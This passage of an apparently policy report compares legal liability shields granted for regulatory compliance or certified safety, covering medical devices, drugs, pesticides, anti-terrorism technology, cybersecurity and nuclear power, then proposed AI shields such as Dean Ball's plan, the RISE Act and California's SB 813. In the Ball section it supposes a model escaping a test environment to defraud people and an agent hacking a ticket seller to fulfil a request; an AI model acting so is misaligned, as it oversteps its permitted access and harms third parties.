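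In 1996 the Court had refused the same protection to a device cleared under the 510(k) procedure, the route that TruDi took, because the FDA had checked only that the device resembled an older one. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on an application for premarket approval, weighing the device's benefits against its risks. In 2005 it cleared 3,148 devices under 510(k) and gave premarket approval to 32. The *Riegel* decision therefore protects a small group of devices that the FDA has judged reasonably safe and effective. Their makers need its permission for any change that affects safety.

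The protection is partial. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2012) explains that the decision bars claims only to the extent that they would hold the maker to requirements different from the federal ones. A patient may still be able to sue if, for example, the maker departed from the approved design.

Brand-name drugs also go through a demanding review, but their makers get much less protection. Diana Levine lost part of her arm after a clinician injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan in a way that let it reach an artery. The approved label warned of this danger but did not rule out the method. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in her favour. Congress had written no preemption clause for prescription drugs, and Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for FDA approval. In *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), the Court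 explained that, to escape liability, such a maker has to show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for a stronger warning and that the FDA would not allow one.

A generic drug's label has to match the brand's, so its maker cannot strengthen a warning on its own. The Court therefore barred claims over generic labels in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011). In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), it also barred design claims, overturning a $21 million award to Karen Bartlett, whose reaction to a generic painkiller had destroyed much of her skin. A patient's right to sue can now depend on whether the pharmacist supplied the brand-name or generic version of the same drug.

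| Product | What the agency reviews | Does the statute expressly preempt state requirements? | Can the maker strengthen a warning alone? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device cleared under 510(k) | Similarity to an older device | Yes | Often | Most claims allowed |
| Device with premarket approval | Safety and effectiveness | Yes | Only in limited cases | Most claims barred |
| Brand-name drug | Safety and effectiveness | No | Yes | Warning claims usually allowed |
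| Generic drug | Equivalence to the brand | No | No | Most warning and design claims barred |

The depth of the review explains why courts treat the two kinds of device differently, but it does not explain the drug cases. Generic drug makers are protected because they cannot change the product, which has little to do with how careful they are. An AI developer that passed a voluntary test and could alter its model the next day would be in Wyeth's position. The reasoning in *Riegel* would not by itself protect that developer, though Congress could still choose to. If Congress copied the device rule and froze each approved model, it would also delay safety fixes.

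### The Roundup decision of 2026

In June 2026 the Supreme Court extended *Riegel* to pesticide labels. John Durnell had used Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved the label and repeatedly concluded that the active ingredient, glyphosate, was unlikely to cause cancer.

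In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for seven of nine justices that federal law barred Durnell's claim. Monsanto had to use the label the EPA had approved, so a state could not require a different one. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability from popular weed killer* (2026) reports that Monsanto's owner, Bayer, faced thousands of similar lawsuits. Some claims on other grounds, such as defective design, may survive.

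The majority made the protection depend on what the EPA had reviewed. In 2005 the Court had declined to bar claims by farmers who said a weedkiller had stunted their crops. Kavanaugh distinguished that case because the EPA had not assessed whether that weedkiller worked, whereas it had assessed whether Roundup was safe. The Texas court made a similar distinction in the air-bag case.

Durnell objected that new evidence can appear after an approval. Kavanaugh replied that manufacturers must report harmful effects, that the EPA can demand more data or a new label at any time, and that it must review each registration every 15 years. Anyone can also petition the EPA to act and challenge a refusal in court. The EPA re-examined glyphosate after the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified it as probably carcinogenic, and still concluded that it was not likely to cause cancer. Regulators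 in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union share that view, so Roundup is a poor example of a regulator ignoring new evidence. But in 2022 a federal appeals court set aside the EPA's 2020 decision on glyphosate, and the approved label still protected Monsanto.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissented. Under the pesticide statute, registration is evidence that a label is lawful, but it is not a defence if the label turns out to lack a necessary warning. Her example was a Roundup label that the EPA approved in 1999. The agency soon found that the product could leak or spray onto people who followed the directions, and it penalised Monsanto. Jackson also disputed that Monsanto was as powerless as a generic drug maker, because the EPA had let pesticide makers add cancer warnings without prior approval at least six times.

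### Did protected products become more dangerous?

In *Responses to Liability Immunization*, Gentry and McMichael (2020) compared device approvals in high-risk and low-risk categories before and after the *Riegel* decision gave companies protection from liability. If liability had been holding companies back, approvals should have risen most in high-risk categories, where lawsuits were most likely. Approvals did rise in those categories relative to low-risk ones.

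That is good evidence that device makers respond to liability, but it doesn't show whether patients were better off. Lawsuits may have been keeping valuable but risky devices off the market, or devices that were too dangerous, and a count of approvals doesn't show which. Gentry and McMichael also found changes in how doctors treated patients with devices, which is consistent with liability moving from manufacturers to doctors.

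According to the Cato Institute's (2024) summary of Galasso and Luo's work, lawsuits against devices with premarket approval fell after 2008, which prevented the drop in new products that litigation otherwise caused. The summary does not report whether those devices injured more people as a result.

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025), a newer study, examines injuries, but after a different change in the law. It uses FDA records, patents and health insurance claims to compare types of medical device that the FDA had deregulated with types that it had not. Deregulation led to more and better new devices, more companies entering the market and cheaper procedures. Severe adverse events did not increase overall, and they fell for mature technologies and where liability was higher. Rogers thinks that liability and safety standards partly replaced premarket review.

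Companies in that study lost a regulatory check but could still be sued, whereas *Riegel* removed liability and left the review in place. The results therefore do not directly test preemption, but they suggest that removing liability would be risky where premarket review is weak or absent, as it is for most AI.

### Michigan's immunity for approved drugs

Michigan gave drug makers more protection than any other state did. Under a 1995 law, the maker or seller of a drug was immune from product liability if the FDA had approved the drug and the drug and its label complied with that approval. Supporters argued that liability was limiting research and discouraging safer drugs, according to the Michigan Legislature's *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate* (2024). A company lost the immunity if it had bribed an FDA official, or had intentionally withheld or misrepresented information that would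 have led the FDA to refuse or withdraw approval.

The law left Michigan residents out of national settlements. Male patients elsewhere shared a settlement of hundreds of millions of dollars over Risperdal, an antipsychotic drug that they said had made them grow breasts, but courts dismissed the Michigan patients' claims. The state's Medicaid programme, which pays for the care of people on low incomes, could not recover what it had spent on the resulting operations. Although the law was written for product liability, a state appeal court used it in 2011 to throw out a $20 million fraud claim against Merck. The attorney general had alleged that Merck defrauded Medicaid by misrepresenting the safety of Vioxx, a painkiller that increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

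The exception for withheld information did little to help claimants. Critics told the legislature that intentional misrepresentation is hard to prove. A federal appeals court had made the exception even harder to use in 2004, when it held that claimants could generally rely on it only if the FDA had found that the company deceived the agency. Another appeals court disagreed in 2006, and the Supreme Court split evenly on the question in 2008.

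Michigan's repeal of the immunity took effect on February 13, 2024. Opponents of the repeal had suggested replacing the immunity with a rebuttable presumption that an approved drug was safe. According to Faegre Drinker's *Michigan Repeals Pharma Immunity Provision*, the repeal left in place a rebuttable presumption of non-liability and limits on non-economic damages, such as those for pain.

The Michigan law is better evidence of how immunity affects compensation for injured people than of how it affects drug companies' care. Drug companies sell the same drugs with the same labels in every state, and Michigan has about 3 percent of the country's population. The immunity removed only a small part of the damages a company could expect to pay, so it was unlikely to make drugs more dangerous or to increase research much. If a single small state shielded AI developers, its residents would probably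 lose their claims while the models stayed the same.

### The European Union keeps the lopsided rule

The EU's revised *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) writes a rule close to the common-law one into statute. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for national laws according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It applies to software, whether run on the customer's device or in the cloud, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. It exempts free, open-source software developed and supplied outside commercial activity.

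A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take relevant safety requirements into account, but a product that meets them can still be defective. If a claimant shows that the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes that it was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Once the EU AI Act's safety duties for high-risk systems apply, a developer that breached one could face this presumption.

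A manufacturer has a defence if the product was defective because it complied with legal requirements. This is much narrower than a general compliance defence. It protects a company that the law required to build in the defect, but not one that met a minimum standard and could have done better.

Manufacturers can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence for certain products. For software, that time can include the whole period when the manufacturer controls the product, for instance through its ability to send updates. A developer that keeps updating a model may therefore have to keep up with new knowledge about its dangers. This standard rises in a sense, but a court applies it after an injury, so the developer cannot know in advance that it has done enough.

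The directive also bars member states from limiting a manufacturer's liability under it, even with a cap on damages. France or Germany, for example, could not offer developers immunity from claims under the directive in return for a good safety score unless the EU changed it. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, privacy violations or discrimination, so national law still governs most claims for those.

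The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a developer's or user's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Fault-based claims over AI therefore remain subject to 27 sets of national rules.

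### Experts, juries and missing information

The best argument for a compliance defence is that a regulator can consider everyone a product affects. Justice Scalia pointed out in *Riegel* that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped. The FDA can approve a device with great risks if its benefits are large and the alternatives are poor. It approved a heart pump for children, for example, even though fewer than half of the children who used it survived.

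Manufacturers also want one set of rules, because a company that sells the same product in 50 states cannot follow 50 juries that disagree about its design. The same problem applies to AI developers, who usually offer the same model everywhere. Kavanaugh added in *Durnell* that the law does not ordinarily punish companies for doing what the government required. That argument is strong when an agency dictates the wording of a label, but weaker when the regulator sets only a minimum score that the developer is free to exceed.

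*The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2010) also examines an economic argument for the defence, as applied to drugs and devices. If a regulator already requires more care than the threat of damages would produce, that threat may raise prices without making the product safer. This is true only if the regulator's standard is demanding and covers the risks that matter. But very demanding approval can keep out smaller companies that cannot afford the studies, as Justice Thomas noted in *Durnell*.

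The main argument against the defence is that regulators lack information about risks. Horvath, in *Medical Device Dangers*, argues that information about a device's risks is expensive to produce and that lawsuits give manufacturers a reason to produce it. Horvath cites as many as 83,000 deaths and 1.7 million injuries from medical devices in a decade, but those totals cover devices in general and don't show how much harm preemption caused. FDA officials long regarded lawsuits as a second layer of protection, according to the Michigan Legislature, though the agency sided with Medtronic in *Riegel*.

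Outsiders can at least see when a standard is out of date and press the regulator to update it. Withheld information is harder to deal with because neither the regulator nor the injured person knows what is missing. Michigan's law required the injured person to prove deliberate concealment. The EU's directive instead lets a claimant with a plausible case demand relevant evidence, and the court presumes the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't hand it over. Under *Merck v. Albrecht*, the drug maker must likewise show that it told the FDA what it knew. An AI statute could require a developer claiming the shield to prove that it gave the evaluator all its relevant test results and incident reports.

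## Which laws already give legal protection in return for proven safety?

Compliance defences protect companies for obeying rules they already had to obey. Some American laws instead reward a voluntary step, such as submitting an anti-terrorism product for government review or following a recognised cybersecurity framework. The drafters of several AI bills have borrowed from these laws. The limit on nuclear operators' liability does not depend on any safety score, but each operator must help pay for the others' accidents.

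### Anti-terrorism technology

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, companies that sold products such as bomb detectors feared that one missed bomb could bankrupt them. Congress responded with the *Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002*, or SAFETY Act. It lets the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) limit what the seller of an approved technology may owe after an act of terrorism. Equipment, services and software can all qualify.

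The basic level of approval is called Designation. According to DHS's *Designations*, the seller has to show that the technology works, either in operational testing or through earlier use. DHS also considers the size of the seller's possible liability and whether the seller would be likely to keep the technology off the market without protection. Few other shields depend on that last factor.

A designated seller must carry as much liability insurance as DHS requires, and cannot owe more than that amount for all claims from one attack. DHS may not require more insurance than the seller can buy without unreasonably distorting the technology's price. The limit therefore depends on the insurance market, not on the harm an attack could do. Suppose DHS required $50 million in insurance and a faulty detector contributed to $500 million in losses. The victims could collect at most $50 million from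 the seller, with no punitive damages. The court would also reduce each victim's award by any compensation they were entitled to from other sources, such as their own insurance. The Act provides no fund for the remaining losses.

A seller can also apply for Certification. DHS then reviews the design, along with safety and hazard analyses supplied by the seller, and decides whether the technology will perform as intended, matches the seller's specifications and is safe to use. If DHS certifies the technology, courts presume that the seller has the "government contractor defence", which ordinarily protects companies that build equipment to the government's specifications. The presumption applies even if the customer was private. To overcome it, a claimant must show that the seller acted fraudulently or with wilful misconduct when it gave DHS information, not just that the product was badly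 designed.

A Designation normally lasts five years and can be renewed. Anything the seller deploys in that time stays protected for as long as it is in use. DHS can ask for better performance at renewal, though the Act does not require the standard to rise. Lifetime protection may be reasonable for a metal detector, but it could protect an old AI model long after much safer ones were available.

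DHS has approved more than 1,000 technologies, according to DHS's *The Office of SAFETY Act Implementation*, although some of those approvals will have expired. The certified technologies in DHS's *Approved Technologies* include explosive-detecting dogs, a desktop machine that identifies traces of explosives, the security programme at the Colorado Rockies' baseball stadium and a set of voluntary standards for the security industry. Testers can easily check whether a dog finds hidden explosives, but they would find it much harder to measure how well a stadium's security programme would prevent an attack. A baseball club would also almost certainly guard its stadium without a liability shield.

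Some AI products already have this protection. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv eXpedite Receives DHS SAFETY Act Designation Alongside Evolv Express* reports that both of Evolv Technology's main weapons-detection systems hold a Designation. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of exaggerating Express's ability to detect weapons and ignore harmless objects, and Evolv settled without admitting the allegations. The accusation concerned advertising, so it does not show that DHS was wrong to approve Express. But DHS keeps sellers' applications confidential, so outsiders cannot easily compare the advertised performance with the evidence behind the approval.

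### The Las Vegas dispute

The SAFETY Act came closest to a test in court after October 1, 2017, when a gunman fired into a concert crowd from the Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas and killed 58 people. More than 4,400 claimants sued the hotel's owner, MGM Resorts, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *MGM Resorts Negotiates Settlement of Mass Shooting Litigation*, an account by MGM's lawyers. MGM used the Act to move cases to federal court. In July 2018 it also sued more than 1,000 victims, according to MPR News' *MGM files lawsuits denying liability over Las Vegas shooting* (2018). It sought a ruling that it owed them nothing and did not ask them for money.

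MGM had no approval of its own. It relied on the DHS certification of Contemporary Services Corporation, the concert's security firm, and argued that only that firm could be liable under the Act, according to Snopes' *Mandalay Bay Suing Mass Shooting Victims*. This was a bold argument because the firm guarded the concert, while many victims blamed the hotel for letting the gunman carry an arsenal up to his room.

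The Act also applies only if the homeland security secretary determines that an attack was an act of terrorism, and the secretary had not done so. Fortune's *MGM Sues Las Vegas Shooting Victims* (2018) noted that the FBI had not called the shooting terrorism because the gunman had no clear motive. The Act's definition covers unlawful acts that cause harm in the United States by means intended to cause mass destruction, injury or other loss, and it does not mention motive.

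No judge decided whether MGM was right. In 2020 a court approved an $800 million settlement in which MGM admitted no liability. Insurers paid $751 million and MGM paid $49 million, according to JURIST's *MGM Resorts reach settlement with Las Vegas shooting victims* (2020). MGM also agreed to drop its suits against the victims, Security Magazine reported. Inside Government Contracts' *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies* (2015) reported that no court had yet tested the Act's protections, and the settlement left the main questions open.

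The number of approvals suggests that companies still value the shield. Nobody knows whether it has made anyone safer, because terrorist attacks are too rare to usefully compare technologies with and without the shield, and attacks deterred by stadium security can't be counted.

### Cybersecurity programmes

Data breaches are common enough to provide better evidence, but few researchers have collected it. Several states protect businesses that had a good security programme when hackers stole their customers' data. Ohio's 2018 law, *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, became the model for others. It gives a business an affirmative defence if its written programme "reasonably conforms" to a listed framework, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The programme required depends on the size of the business, the sensitivity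 of its data and the cost of better security.

Connecticut's *An Act Incentivizing the Adoption of Cybersecurity Standards for Businesses* (2021) and Texas's *Cybersecurity Program* (2025) block only punitive damages, which Texas calls exemplary damages. Utah's *Cybersecurity Affirmative Defense Act* (2021) offers a broader defence.

| State | What the shield blocks | What the business needs | Time to adopt a revised framework |
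|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Tort claims that poor security led to a breach | A written programme based on a listed framework | One year |
| Utah | Claims over poor security, a poor response to a breach or a failure to notify people | A programme based on a listed framework, or a reasonable one of its own | One year in most cases |
| Connecticut | Punitive damages in tort claims | A programme based on a listed framework, and no gross negligence | Six months |
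| Texas | Punitive damages | Fewer than 250 employees and a programme suited to its size | Usually one year, or longer if the framework allows |

If a qualifying business loses a customer's data, the customer can still recover full compensation in Connecticut or Texas, but may recover nothing in tort in Ohio. The weaker shields in Connecticut and Texas may also do less to change behaviour. Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm that defends companies, complains in *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches* that the Texas law does little to change the risks businesses face. The law also requires only "simplified" measures, such as password policies and staff training, from businesses with fewer than 20 employees.

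Under Utah's law, a business loses the defence if it knew of a threat, failed to take known remedies within a reasonable time, and suffered a breach as a result. Utah does not treat a risk assessment by itself as notice of a threat, so that businesses are not discouraged from looking for weaknesses. An AI statute could borrow both provisions, so that developers would have to fix known dangers to keep their shield but could test for unknown ones without risking it.

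Iowa's 2023 law makes its shield against data-breach lawsuits too expensive. A business must spend at least as much on its security programme as its "maximum probable loss". Quinn Emanuel's *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025) gives the example of a business with $5 million in probable losses from a breach, which would have to spend $5 million to qualify. Few businesses would spend that much to avoid a lawsuit that may never come. At the other extreme, Tennessee and Nebraska require no security programme and bar class actions over a breach unless the business was grossly negligent or worse (Crowell & Moring, *Reducing Your Exposure*, 2026).

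All four laws in the table have a standard that can rise without new legislation. Expert bodies revise the frameworks, and a business has a fixed time to comply with revisions to the one it chose. Of the existing shields, these laws are the closest to the rising safety standard proposed for AI. But the frameworks describe what a business should do, and a revision does not necessarily make breaches less likely.

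A business qualifies for the defence by following a procedure, and needs the defence only when that procedure has failed to prevent a breach. A performance condition might instead require the business to withstand a certain proportion of simulated attacks.

Even compliance with a procedure can be hard to verify. Shackelford, Boustead and Makridis (2023) note in *Defining "Reasonable" Cybersecurity* that the business has to prove it qualifies. Many of the frameworks have no standard certification process, according to Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation*. A company that expected a quick dismissal could face a long dispute between experts over whether its programme was good enough.

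Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, vetoed a similar bill in 2024 because it would have protected businesses that only "substantially" complied with minimum standards. He wrote that this "incentivizes doing the minimum" (WQCS's *Governor Vetoes 4 Bills*, 2024). The bill's sponsor replied that full compliance "is nearly impossible", partly because the standards change so often (Florida Trend's *Liability Protection*). Both concerns are reasonable. A shield that a company loses over one late software update offers little protection, but the word "substantially" leaves courts to decide how many failures to allow.

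### Have the cybersecurity shields reduced breaches?

A working group of the Conference of Western Attorneys General argued that businesses would spend more on security if doing so reduced their legal risk, and would report breaches sooner if reporting did not expose them to lawsuits. The group could not agree on which security framework to require. It thought small businesses should get no special treatment, because stolen data can do the same harm whatever the size of the business that lost it. It praised Ohio's law but said it would have to watch whether the law led businesses to invest in security.

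It is still unclear whether the state laws have improved security. Shackelford and colleagues found little data on how many organisations had adopted the frameworks that the laws rely on. Dissent (2021) noted in *As States Offer Data Breach 'Safe Harbors,' Not All Companies Are Receptive* that lawyers expected some companies to ignore the offer because qualifying would be too much work. Companies that already followed a framework for other reasons could claim the shield at little extra cost, but it would not have made them more secure.

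Reported breaches in the United States rose from 1,278 in 2019 to 3,158 in 2024, according to the count Quinn Emanuel cites. Most states had no shield and attacks were increasing everywhere, so the rise doesn't show that the shields failed. A fair test would compare similar businesses in states with and without a shield, but that would be difficult because a company with customers in 50 states usually has one security programme for all of them. Small local businesses would be better subjects, and the Texas law, which covers only businesses with fewer than 250 employees, may eventually make this comparison possible.

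### Nuclear power

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because companies would not build nuclear plants while insurers refused to cover the worst accidents. The Act limits what the industry can owe after an accident, and in 2024 Congress extended it to the end of 2065. An operator needs a federal licence to run a reactor, but the limit on its liability does not depend on how safely it runs the reactor.

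The money for victims comes in two layers. The operator of a large nuclear plant buys $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country owes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, plus a possible 5 percent surcharge. Operators pay this in instalments of at most about $25 million a year per reactor. With around 95 reactors taking part, the two layers provide roughly $16 billion. Congress has promised to consider further help after a larger accident, but has not set aside money for it. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has come to several times $16 billion.

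The United States has never needed the second layer. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, private insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

A company with 20 reactors could owe more than $3 billion for an accident at another company's plant, which gives it a reason to care how other operators behave. The operator that caused the accident would owe no more per reactor than the others, so the shared payments do little to punish carelessness directly. An operator's own losses are a stronger deterrent. The accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a nearly new reactor, and cleaning it up cost about $1 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the limit on liability was worth only about $600,000 a year per reactor, which suggests that the limit removes little of the incentive to be careful.

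### Do nuclear operators keep one another safe?

Nuclear operators inspect one another. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, much as one did at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania two years later, but the lesson never reached the operators there. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, partly to prevent such failures. INPO's teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. At a private meeting, the heads of the companies learn how their plants compare. The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves, considers the grades when it sets premiums.

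Safety improved a great deal in the following decades. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO, gives much of the credit to pressure from other operators. One of his cases is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which the federal regulator shut down in 1987 after finding that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board to act, and the company's top executives left. But INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect, so it may have needed the backing of a regulator that could close the plant.

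The regulator also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and plants earn more money when they run without interruption. Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that plants sold to independent power companies, which kept more of the profit from running them well, did not become less safe and improved on some measures. The effects of regulation and profit are hard to separate from INPO's.

The shared payments are even less likely to explain why the operators founded INPO. At the time, each operator owed at most $5 million per reactor for another company's accident. They had more to fear from a second accident that turned the public against nuclear power and closed all their plants. Congress raised the payment to $63 million in 1988, after INPO was well established. The threat of having to pay may now help keep the system going.

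Peer inspection has also failed badly. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO nor the federal regulator noticed the damage in time. INPO keeps its grades confidential. This may encourage plant staff to be frank with inspectors, but it also prevents the public from checking whether the grades are deserved.

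The most capable AI models also come from only a few companies, and a disaster at one could lead to restrictions on them all. Sharing the cost of a disaster might give them more reason to inspect one another. But most nuclear operators in 1979 were local monopolies, so they lost little by showing one another how their plants worked. AI developers compete directly and would be much more reluctant to let a rival's engineers examine their models.

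## What shields have been proposed for AI, and what became of them?

American legislators considered several liability shields for AI developers in 2025 and 2026. The strongest would have given immunity to developers that published documents or held a certificate from a private body. None of those became law. Texas and California enacted weaker versions, which do little to protect a developer from lawsuits by people its system has injured.

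| Proposal | What the developer has to do | What it gets | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean Ball's plan, April 2025 | Hold a certificate from a licensed private body | No tort liability for users' misuse | Not enacted, though California considered a similar idea |
| Federal RISE Act, June 2025 | Publish and update documents about the model | Immunity for errors when professionals use it | Not enacted |
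| Texas AI law, 2025 | Follow a recognised risk framework and discover its own violation | A defence against state penalties | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 813, early version | Hold a certificate from a private body | An affirmative defence | Replaced |
| California SB 813, May 2025 | Hold a certificate from a private body | A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | Replaced |
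| California SB 813, final version | Have an audit done to a recognised standard | The audit counts as evidence | Signed in September 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444, February 2026 | Publish a safety protocol and a report | Immunity for mass harm, unless intentional or reckless | Stalled in May 2026 |

No proposal in the table specified a result that a model had to achieve. Ball's plan and California's early versions would have allowed certificates to depend on measured results, but private certifiers would have chosen the tests and passing scores. The other proposals rewarded developers for following a procedure or disclosing information.

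### Certification in return for protection over misuse

The policy analyst Dean Ball published the most detailed plan, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), while he was a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI. Ball proposed that a government commission license several private bodies to certify developers and audit them every year. Developers could choose whether to take part. A certified developer would not be liable in tort for harm that other people caused by misusing its models. If a gang used a model to write fraudulent emails, for example, the victims could sue the gang but not the developer.

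A developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would also remain liable for its own use of a model, for instance if the model escaped from a test environment and began defrauding people online. Claims under civil rights and consumer protection statutes would continue as before.

Ball mainly argues that AI is a platform, like electricity or the telephone network. Fraud victims cannot sue the phone company over a criminal's call. People use intelligence for nearly everything, so a court could call almost any misuse of AI foreseeable. Claimants also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and the American developer Anthropic. If Manus harmed someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, even if it had contributed little to the harm. Chance would decide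 which cases came first, and their verdicts would set the first rules for the whole industry.

One weakness of the comparison with the phone network is that a developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, whereas a phone company cannot design its network to block a call because it is fraudulent. Ball even lists monitoring for illicit requests and resistance to manipulation among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. If nobody else can take those precautions, removing damages for misuse would leave the certificate as the developer's main legal reason to take them.

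Ball also objects that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent in the American vaccine programme. That is a good argument for a compensation fund, but Ball's plan does not include one.

AI agents would make the limits of this shield hard to define. Suppose a user tells an agent to find cheap concert tickets and the agent breaks into a ticket seller's computer. The user has not obviously misused the agent, so the developer might still be liable. But the developer would argue that the user's instructions were careless, and a court would have to rule on that argument before deciding whether the shield applied.

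Ball suggests two weaker versions. One would give full protection only for smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage. Above that limit, the developer would get a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no protection. The other would offer only this presumption, whatever the size of the harm, though Ball expects some developers would then decline to join.

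Under Ball's plan, legislators could later judge the private certifying bodies by how many injuries and how much property damage involved models from the developers they oversaw. This is the closest the plan comes to requiring a particular result. It would measure harm in real use, but it would apply to the certifiers and affect developers only indirectly.

### Rewards for disclosure and procedure

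In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act (US Senate, *S. 2081*, 2025), which covers AI that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use in serving clients. The bill would make developers immune from civil liability for the AI's errors if, before release, they published a "model card" describing the system's training data, testing, performance and limitations, and a "model specification" setting out how they intended it to behave. Developers would also have to give professionals clear information about known failures and suitable uses. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, and it would not bar claims of fraud.

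Developers have to report performance in the model card, but the performance can be poor. A legal research tool that invented a court case in one of every ten answers could qualify if its developer disclosed that error rate. Supporters could reply that a lawyer who knows the rate will check the cases, and that professionals already have a duty to understand their tools. That reply resembles Herbosch's view that a user who understands the risk should bear part of the blame.

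The client is in a weaker position. A patient who sues for malpractice usually has to prove that the doctor was negligent, and a doctor who reasonably relied on a well-documented system may not have been. If the developer is immune as well, the patient gets nothing from either.

The bill has one standard that could rise, which requires the developer to prepare the model card "as rigorously as or more rigorously than industry peers". Better disclosure by some companies could therefore oblige others to improve theirs, but this would improve the documents, not the safety of the product. A developer that discovers a serious new type of failure has 30 days to update the documents, but it can keep its immunity without fixing the problem, provided its conduct is not reckless. Utah's cybersecurity law is stricter, because a business there can lose its defence by failing to remedy a known threat.

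The RISE Act would have overridden state claims throughout the country. Its proposed starting date, December 1, 2025, passed without Congress enacting it.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans a short list of intentional abuses, such as developing AI to encourage suicide. A company can avoid liability under the Act if it discovered its own violation through an internal review and substantially followed NIST's risk framework for generative AI or another recognised framework. This gives companies a reason to look for their own violations. But only the state attorney general can enforce the Act, so the defence protects a company from state penalties but not from an injured person's negligence or product liability claim.

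### How California's shield shrank

California's SB 813 began as a strong shield. In an early version, summarised by the law firm Pillsbury, the state attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have given the developer an affirmative defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, unless intentional misconduct had caused the harm. Even a very careless developer could therefore have kept its protection.

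By May 2025 the bill offered only a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A claimant could overcome it with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption. That would have been much easier than overcoming the Texas presumption that protected Honda. A presumption of reasonable care would also have been little use against a strict liability claim.

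The May version came closer than any other AI bill described here to a rising safety standard. Each private certifier needed a plan to develop "measurable standards" for judging how well developers reduced risk, and had to specify which updates would require a new certificate. A developer got the presumption only if its system was certified when the injury happened, so a certificate that had lapsed since release would not help. The attorney general could remove a certifier whose methods had become obsolete, or whose certified system had caused significant harm. But the bill set no minimum level of safety, and the attorney general could not change a certifier's plan.

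The committee warned that the presumption could make trials more complex and add to the courts' costs. The shield was meant to reduce legal uncertainty, but it could have made some lawsuits longer because the parties might have had to argue about the certificate as well as the accident.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version of SB 813 on September 9, 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which contains neither the defence nor the presumption. Developers do not have to be audited, and the state has until January 2028 to set the criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an auditor's adherence to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

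This is the weakest protection on the ladder. It may still help a developer if the judge would otherwise keep the audit from the jury, as the judge in the Bard case did with the FDA clearance. But the clause refers to the audit having taken place, not to its result, and an injured person might well use an unfavourable report against the developer.

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and, from 2029, bars unregistered people from auditing compliance with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both measures. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would be creating its own audit system while national and international standards were still developing. Newsom called for national rules, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs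 legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

Some other states have been cautious about IVOs too. Virginia opted for a study and Connecticut for a pilot programme. A bill in Ohio goes further and includes a legal presumption for developers.

### Illinois: from a shield for disasters to compulsory audits

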